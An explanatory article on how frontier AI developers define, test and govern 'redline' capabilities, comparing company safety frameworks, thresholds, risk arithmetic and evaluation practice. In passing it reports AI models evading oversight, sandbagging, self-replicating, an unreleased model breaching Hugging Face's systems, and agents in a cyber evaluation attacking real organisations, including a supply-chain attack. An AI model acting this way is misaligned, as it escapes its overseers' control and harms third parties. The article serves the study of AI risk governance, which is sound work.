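# Redline capabilities in frontier AI models: how they are identified, disclosed and handled

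## What a redline capability is

A redline capability is an AI ability that a developer, a law or an international agreement has named in advance as dangerous enough to need special handling. Once a model has the ability, some actions are forbidden, or are allowed only after the developer puts stated protections in place. Two common examples are helping a person with little training make a biological weapon and breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. The idea applies to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because such abilities are likely to appear in them first.

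No official body has defined "redline capability", and most of the documents that matter in practice use other terms. AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds (written descriptions of the level of ability at which special requirements begin) and state what happens when a model reaches one. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish "thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "systemic risk tiers". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a non-profit that tests frontier models, covers these texts together, and they are clearly similar in kind.

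### Three meanings

People who call for AI red lines can mean different things by the phrase. Some mean a capability that no model should have, and think that a model with it should not be built at all. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments, gives the example of a ban on developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

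Companies mostly use a weaker definition, under which the capability may exist as long as certain protections are in place before the next step. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for capabilities that could open new ones. A model at High needs protections before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a still weaker definition in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), where a threshold marks the point at which a model's potential risks call for "deeper inspection" and, only in some cases, stronger protections.

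Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows that reaching one of these lines does not automatically rule out release. Google may release a model that has reached a misuse threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. That judgment depends partly on whether other publicly available models are about as capable and have few protections, since Google's release would then add little risk.

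Most international calls for red lines concern conduct, meaning things that no AI system should do or that nobody should do with one. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as bans on AI uses and behaviours that are too dangerous to allow "under any circumstances". Its examples include handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system and deploying systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human. Many chatbots could pass for a person in a short exchange, but under this definition that ability breaks no rule until somebody uses it to deceive.

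The organisers do not distinguish between these meanings. They explain "behaviors" as what AI systems can do, which describes capability, and they cite OpenAI's rule on Critical cyber capabilities as evidence that companies have begun to put red lines into practice. But that rule halts development only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, so it is a condition and not a ban that holds "under any circumstances". A company and a diplomat who both endorse red lines may therefore not have endorsed the same thing. The term "redline capability" properly covers bans on capabilities and conditions attached to capabilities. Bans on conduct are a related subject that requires different evidence.

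### How the idea spread

The company version came first, when METR introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy used AI Safety Levels to match levels of capability with the protections each would require. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

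Other developers followed within weeks. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies that published policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. In December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced a risk scale from low to critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below after protections, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below.

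In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They came from several continents and included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to check how close each model was to breaching them. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no protection could keep its risks below the thresholds.

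The Seoul commitments are voluntary and let each company decide what it finds intolerable. Signatories may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the protections in place or the setting in which it operates. A risk threshold might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. Risk is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to measure, and most companies have chosen capabilities. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. In the March 2025 edition of its survey, METR observed that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

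Governments took a smaller step at the same summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations committed to develop shared thresholds, including agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without protections, but they did not set any.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which favoured domestic regulation and international cooperation to enforce red lines. On 22 September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, took the issue to the United Nations and asked governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed the call at its launch, and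 the totals later passed 300 and 90. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers report that the same six subjects came up independently in every workshop they held: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattack capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is some evidence of agreement, but the organisers convened the workshops themselves, and people agree on subjects much more easily than on thresholds. Lethal autonomous weapons and children's safety are also largely questions of how people use AI, which testing a model's abilities would not settle.

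### What the frameworks call their redlines

Organizations use different names for similar ideas. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework uses "red lines" for intolerable thresholds and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

| Framework | Names for its thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | High capability, Critical capability |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Capability Thresholds |
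| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Critical Capability Levels, Tracked Capability Levels |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Red lines, yellow lines |

Some of these names may not last. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July centers on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with its notes on AI Safety Levels in an appendix. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The language of thresholds has also spread beyond the companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends capability thresholds "set in advance" wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Employees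 of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei contributed to the report, but it does not represent those companies' positions.

### The basic concepts

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a company builds a machine that can cut a working house key from a photograph of the original.

A burglar with a crowbar can already get into some houses. The machine's *uplift* is how much it raises the burglar's chance of success, or speed, beyond what other available tools give. Uplift therefore depends on the user's skill and what else they have. The machine adds a lot for a beginner but little for a skilled lockpicker, just as an AI model that only repeats a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook.

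The company might ask customers for proof of address, keep a record of every key and refuse photographs taken from across the street. These are *safeguards*, which lower the chance of harm without changing what the machine can do. For an AI model, safeguards include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and checking who its users are.

Someone who steals the complete design file can build the machine at home without showing proof of address. An AI model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, are like that design file. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Safety frameworks therefore treat the theft of weights as a danger in its own right.

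A company's own staff may use a model before it is released to the public. This is called *internal deployment*, and a redline capability can cause harm at this stage too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, when the model runs in isolated environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. OpenAI had recent reason to be careful, because in July 2026 one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

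Researchers distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, which they call propensity. A model that refuses every request for attack software may still be fully able to write it if someone gets past the refusals. Where the concern is misuse, a model's good behavior gives limited comfort because the bad intention comes from the user. Propensity matters more where the concern is the model's own conduct. For example, Google has a threshold for models that are good at noticing their circumstances and evading basic oversight, but it may accept a model above that threshold if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make this ability dangerous.

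### From a test score to a decision

The developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, tests it on twenty practice networks. The developer expects a modest improvement on the previous model, which broke into three, but Heron breaks into fourteen.

The meaning of this score depends on decisions the developer made long before the test. It had to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to be redlines, and word them so that people could later tell whether a model had crossed one. Suppose the redline is "can break into a hardened corporate network without human help". The testers must then find out whether fourteen is the most that Heron can do. Better tools, better instructions or further training might raise the score, and trying to bring out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. The testers must also ask whether the practice networks resemble a hardened corporate network.

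Suppose the answers are mixed. Heron has passed the alert level, which the developer set below the redline to leave a safety buffer, but nobody has watched it defeat a real company's defences. Somebody now has to make a determination, the formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold. That decision depends on how much evidence should be required and who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is mixed. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The test results were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before.

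Heron's developer then has to decide which governments and rival developers need to know, and whether to tell them before the analysis is complete. The public is also entitled to an account, usually in a system card, the document published with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The developer has to work out how much detail will let outsiders judge its decision without helping attackers.

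Deciding who gets access is harder still, because people who defend networks want Heron too. The developer could offer gated access, limited to users it has vetted, but it must decide whom to trust and how to tell when that trust was misplaced. Its own engineers may already have been using Heron for a week. Most descriptions of the process cover internal access and security late, but both become urgent on the day of the test. The developer needs to establish who inside the company may run the model, what the model may reach while it runs, and whether an intruder could copy the weights.

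So far everyone has relied on the developer's account of its own model. An outside body might check the tests and safeguards, if it has enough access and enough independence to disagree. Even a sound check of Heron doesn't settle what happens when a competitor releases a model with the same score and fewer protections. Google acknowledges in its framework that some protections reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones.

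## Deciding which capabilities are redlines

Developers choose redlines by working backwards from a harm severe enough to justify special rules. They trace the steps an attacker, or a misbehaving model, would have to complete to cause it. Then they look for the step that stops people today and describe the AI ability that would remove that obstacle. This description becomes the capability threshold. Security specialists call this work threat modelling, and a threat model is the resulting account of who could cause the harm and how.

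Google follows roughly this method. It analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines each of its Critical Capability Levels as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so.

### From a harm to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Someone trying to start an epidemic could fail at any of them. A person with a little technical training, for example, might obtain materials but get stuck in the laboratory because nobody is there to explain why an experiment went wrong. In that case, the obstacle is a lack of skill, and the dangerous capability is giving help that makes up for it. OpenAI's lower biological threshold accordingly concerns the help a model gives to "novice" actors.

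Different attackers face different obstacles. A team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs can do basic laboratory work without help. Anthropic thinks such a team would still need one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic therefore sets its threshold for novel weapons at a model that could take the specialist's place.

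Sometimes a company using this method has reason not to set a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological capabilities from its main list. It said that a language model cannot remove barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment, and that the subject is so secret that the company cannot fully study it outside a classified setting. Google, by contrast, kept nuclear and radiological threats under one threshold with chemical and biological ones.

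A model could not do much against its operators' wishes without first noticing how they monitor it and then evading that monitoring, and Google has a threshold for these two abilities. OpenAI worries that a model that can both hack well and pursue long tasks without direction might break out of its test environment or disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to track every other risk.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

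The procedure depends on somebody having thought of the path to harm, and on a guess about which step is the real obstacle. For the worst harms, there are few past attempts to check that guess against.

### Which harms are severe enough

OpenAI has published the clearest rule for deciding which capabilities to track. It drew partly on a framework from Meta, and it requires a risk to meet five criteria:

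- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** A plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, by OpenAI's definition of it.
- **Net new.** Without frontier AI, existing tools and resources (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost.
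- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Three areas currently pass: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Measurability is an awkward criterion because a capability can be dangerous even if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI deals with this by keeping a second list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. The list includes sandbagging, where a model underperforms in tests, and autonomous replication, where a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources on its own. Anthropic had already made a similar change in October 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It said it had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats.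 The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would have governments ban autonomous replication, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both downgraded it.

The size of harm that counts as severe varies enormously. OpenAI sets its floor at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's Senate Bill 53 has a much lower one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with that law and with the European Union's code, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The two dollar figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would count under the compliance document but fall far below the harms that OpenAI's own thresholds are meant to prevent. (Laws also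 use training compute and revenue to decide which developers they cover, which is a separate question.)

Anthropic gives no general figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and it covers California's definition in a separate document. For novel weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant" harm but gives no figure for either.

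### The thresholds side by side

The table paraphrases the main thresholds. OpenAI's are from April 2025, Anthropic's from July 2026, and Google's from April 2026, when it added Tracked Capability Levels for harms less severe than its critical ones. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are also called CB-1 and CB-2.

| Field | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | Give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats |
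| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish through connected equipment, with no human intervention |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
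| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons of catastrophic potential |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Google, Critical | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Google, Tracked | Give the same actors uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
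| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws |
| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
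| Cyber | Google, Critical | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
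| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress with further acceleration likely |
| AI research | Google, Critical (acceleration) | Have already accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| AI research | Google, Critical (automation) | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
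| Evading control | Google, Tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |

**Biology and chemistry.** No developer gives a figure for how much help from a model is too much. They use terms such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "uplift", which leave room for judgment by whoever decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. They define the baseline for comparison more exactly. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and Google compares with a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because public tools keep improving. If a developer compared each new model only with the previous one, each increase in danger could look small even as the total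 increase became large.

Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is the most specific of the group because it describes the team, its budget and the kind of expert the team lacks. Someone still has to judge whether a model can do what that expert does, without letting anyone try to build the weapon.

Google's two levels differ only in the words "severe" and "significant". A GovAI staff member objected in a personal post, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that Google does not explain the distinction, but welcomed the Tracked levels because they require some protections before a risk becomes severe. The Tracked levels differ from Google's alert thresholds, which signal that a model is approaching a critical level. The yellow lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, are closer to alert thresholds.

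**Cyber.** OpenAI's Critical threshold is hard to apply. It requires "many" well-defended systems, so it is unclear whether a model that found devastating flaws in three and failed on thirty others would meet it. It also covers "all severity levels", which leaves the same doubt about a model that found only the worst flaws. OpenAI had to apply this wording to Astra. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a little more guidance on the lower level, with examples such as long-running stealthy campaigns and attacks that consistently avoid discovery.

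Google's cyber threshold is nearly circular. A model reaches it by giving enough help to cause severe harm, but the threshold does not describe what the model would be doing. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

**AI research.** These thresholds concern the speed of progress, which developers measure differently. OpenAI's Critical level includes a fivefold acceleration, such as producing a new generation of model in four weeks. Anthropic sets its threshold at double the normal rate of progress. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic's figure is lower than OpenAI's, but AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Judging that requires an estimate of how fast research would have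 gone without AI, when the company may also have hired more people and bought more computers.

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but slowdowns in other factors kept the overall pace the same. It made this choice because it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. A company could therefore depend on AI for much of its research and stay below the part of the threshold that concerns speed.

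Google's acceleration level has a different weakness. A model reaches it only after speeding up AI progress, when it is too late for the developer to prepare. OpenAI deals with this by pairing its measure of speed, which it labels a lagging indicator, with a leading indicator, the superhuman research scientist.

### From capability to risk

A risk threshold sets a maximum for the probability of a given harm or for the expected amount of harm. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how it connects to a capability threshold.

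Suppose ten groups a year attempt a biological attack. Without AI, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people, so expected deaths are 10 × 0.001 × 5,000 = 50 a year. Suppose a new model triples the chance of success, and society will tolerate at most 20 additional expected deaths a year from the model.

| | No model | Model without safeguards | Model with safeguards |
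|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.14% |
| Deaths per success | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 50 | 150 | 70 |
| Increase | – | 100 | 20 |

Without safeguards, the model's added risk is five times the tolerance. Safeguards that remove four-fifths of the added chance of success bring it exactly to the tolerance. The tolerance could also be set as a probability, such as a 2% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. If the attempts are independent, the model without safeguards raises that chance from about 1% to about 3%, which would also exceed the tolerance.

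A developer could use the same calculation to set a capability threshold. Suppose attackers make ten attempts and each success kills 5,000 people. A developer willing to accept 20 additional expected deaths could then allow the chance of success to rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000. Any capability that raised it further would exceed the threshold. Nobody could measure so small a difference directly, because by the usual statistical standards an experiment would need more than 100,000 attempts with the model and as many without it.

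The other inputs are no easier to estimate. If a successful attack would kill 500 people instead of 5,000, the unprotected model adds 10 expected deaths and is within the tolerance. If the model also leads twice as many groups to try, and each success kills 5,000, it adds 250. Two careful analysts could disagree by a factor of ten about deaths per success and reach opposite conclusions about release. A small attack and a much rarer pandemic can also have the same expected deaths, although most people would probably want a stricter limit on the pandemic.

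A company cannot learn from testing its model how many people want to start an epidemic, so any estimate of the deaths the model could cause has to assume a number. The estimate is still useful, because a capability threshold set without one depends on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. When OpenAI decides that help to novices is "meaningful", for example, it implicitly judges how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die.

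Google's thresholds mix the two kinds. They are nominally capability levels, but several refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is a quantity of risk. Google does not say how much additional expected harm would meet these thresholds. Anthropic has also moved towards using risk, since its risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the overall level of risk. It has not published a numerical tolerance either.

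### The dispute over persuasion

The list of redlines depends on the criteria, and persuasion is the best test of whether OpenAI's criteria produce a sensible list. OpenAI's first framework had a persuasion category, which the company removed in April 2025.

OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving persuasion out of its framework. The framework covers severe harms as OpenAI defines them, and in the company's view persuasion risks do not fit the criteria. OpenAI also believes that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations.

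The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but said this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief.

The two sides are partly talking about different levels of ability. OpenAI's reasoning works fairly well for ordinary influence operations. Propaganda is old, its effects are hard to measure, and people can often correct them over time, so it fails several of the five criteria. The reasoning works badly for the ability in the old Critical threshold. A model that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything could persuade a laboratory technician to hand over a pathogen or an engineer to switch off a safety system. That would be new, and the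 harm could easily be severe. A better objection to tracking this ability is that no such model may ever exist. But OpenAI created its Research Categories for dangers that are not yet ready for thresholds, and it did not include extreme persuasion among them.

Other developments have also weakened OpenAI's position. Five months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Google threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It agrees with part of OpenAI's case, that such harms develop more slowly and that society can defend itself against them, but it still kept the category.

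OpenAI now has to address the subject, and its compliance framework lists harmful manipulation among its four risks, with election interference as an example. It has not set levels for manipulation, and it still maintains that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be true of election interference, but monitoring would be little help with a model at the old Critical level, which could do its damage before anyone noticed.

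### Vague thresholds and precise ones

The most common complaint about all these thresholds is that they are too vague to bind anyone. A company that wants to release a model can decide that the help it gives is not quite "meaningful". The GovAI staff member's post called Google's threshold on evading control "notably vague" because readers cannot tell which tests would show that a model had reached it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, expressed moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

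Companies reply that precise rules go out of date, and Anthropic's experience supports this. Its first policy specified tests in advance and required a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024 because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and the science of testing was not advanced enough to predict the size of the buffer confidently. A fixed test may also miss a new danger or indicate one long before it exists.

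This reply leaves out one advantage of precise rules, which is that people can see when a company breaks them. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months, and its policy page still includes an admission that it once finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was trivial, but the company knew it had missed the deadline. Nobody could write a similar admission about failing to notice "significant" help, because the term is too imprecise.

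Vague thresholds have also caused problems for the companies that use them. In explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but its uncertainty weakened that case.

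Anthropic's changes to its threshold for AI research show why critics worry. In March 2025 the company split the threshold into two levels, the lower one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The current threshold is much higher than the one Claude Opus 4.6 was close to reaching, and requires models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or a doubling of the pace of progress.

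A more charitable reading is that Anthropic was improving a bad threshold. The lower level had required it to argue that its models would not pursue harmful goals of their own, and the current policy calls for a similar argument under its threshold for misaligned systems. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had judged that the model had not reached the lower level, and it keeps its old policies and a list of changes online. But the argument about harmful goals is now among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. An outsider cannot tell from the documents whether Anthropic was fixing a bad threshold or escaping an inconvenient one, though it was probably doing some of both.

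The argument about outdated rules is stronger for tests, which must change as models do, than for definitions. Google could put a number on "severe" harm, and OpenAI could say roughly how many systems are "many", without any advance in the science. A death toll or a baseline year does not become obsolete when a better model appears. When a company needs to change a threshold, it could judge every model already in training against both the old and the new wording. This would take little extra work and would show whether any model crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

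## Testing whether a model has a redline capability

Testers cannot measure most redline capabilities directly, because that would mean, for example, asking beginners to grow a dangerous pathogen or having a model attack a working hospital's network. Instead, they choose a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills, and infer the danger from the result. They might use making a harmless virus as the proxy for a threshold about helping novices with biological weapons, and breaking into a simulated company network as the proxy for a threshold about hacking.

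A proxy is usually easier or harder than the real task, which affects what its results can show. Suppose the twenty practice networks in the hypothetical Heron example, fourteen of which the model broke into, had no security staff. If Heron had failed on all twenty, its developer could have been fairly confident that it couldn't break into a hardened corporate network, which is harder. Its success on fourteen is weaker evidence about the redline, because a defended network might have stopped it. An easy test is good for ruling out a capability, but showing that a model has it takes a test nearly as hard as the real task.

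Easy tests also tend to be cheap, so developers can start with them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to industry practice, describes three steps. The developer first compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe, and may stop there if the new model is weaker. Otherwise it tests for the specific skill that experts think attackers need but lack. If the model has that skill, the developer simulates a large part of the attack from start to finish. The Forum adds that real assessments are often less orderly. The first step can also miss a dangerous capability, because two models can have similar general scores while one is much better in a narrow and dangerous area.

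### The safety buffer

Developers set the alert level below the redline because models improve between tests and because testers rarely find everything a model can do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports the institute's February estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. If a developer tests every three months and its models improve at that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.6, between tests. If the redline corresponds to tasks that take an expert 20 hours, the developer would need to set its alert level at about 13 hours to avoid crossing the redline between tests. If better tools might also double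 the length of the tasks the model can complete, the alert level falls to about 6.4 hours.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which would have put the same alert at 7.7 hours. Two models then exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI cautions that its curve is not a forecast. This uncertainty probably helps explain why Anthropic gave up on setting the size of its buffer in advance.

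A very wide buffer has drawbacks too, because it triggers expensive tests for models nowhere near the redline. If every new model sets off the alert, staff will stop taking it seriously. The Forum treats closeness to a threshold as a reason to test more deeply. How a company should act on the results is a separate decision.

### When to test

In late 2024 AISI published "pre-deployment" evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Employees may now use a model for weeks before its release, so testing it shortly before release no longer ensures that it is tested before it can do much harm.

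In its guidance *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, issued on 12 October 2026, AISI argued that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building their models. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as addressing gaps in both training and evaluation cycles. AISI does not intend it as a set of requirements, but hopes to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards.

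The Forum notes that a benchmark may reveal little if it is run before fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. A partly trained model can fail a test that the finished model passes easily. A sensible compromise is to run cheap tests repeatedly during training, start the expensive ones when a cheap test reaches the alert level, and test again on the version that people will use.

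Developers also need to run the hacking tests on models they never trained to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks such abilities are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is meant to rule out the second explanation, and much of it is routine work on software and computing budgets. A model's scaffold is the software that connects it to its tools and keeps it working on a task. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that better scaffolding consistently raised cyber scores.

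A model's budget matters just as much. This is the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that it may read and write during a test. When AISI estimates task length, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over several years. It accepts that this understates what the models can do. In its simulated networks, where it tests how far a model can get, it allows up to 100 million tokens.

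Testers also have to remove the safeguards, because a refusal lowers the score as much as a lack of skill does. Developers can switch off classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and can test a version of the model that has had little training to refuse. Developers let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers because they trust it as a testing partner. AISI has also given models access to the open internet, since a human attacker would have that access.

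These conditions make testing dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents (models acting through software tools) had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. The evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access on and classifiers off. One model, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install and trust. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, with tighter control of internet access and monitoring of tests as they run.

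Those controls are necessary, but they may reduce what testers can learn. A model tested with restricted internet access can do less than the same model used by a criminal with full internet access. Testers will have to build realistic imitations of the parts of the internet they block, or accept a wider safety buffer.

No amount of elicitation can prove that a model has reached its limit, so a reasonable standard is to try at least as hard as the most capable attacker in the threat model. Someone who uses a model through the company's website can only vary the instructions, but a government that has stolen the weights could retrain the model for months. A developer worried about theft therefore needs to do some retraining too.

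### Question sets and agent tasks

Question sets are the easiest tests to run. A developer can put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. The Forum recommends using questions that still separate strong models from weak ones, and wording the same question in different ways so that the score does not depend on one phrasing. A set on laboratory biology can show that a model can correctly explain how to diagnose a failed experiment, but not that a beginner would know what to ask or could carry out the advice. Question sets are most useful for ruling out a redline capability in weaker models.

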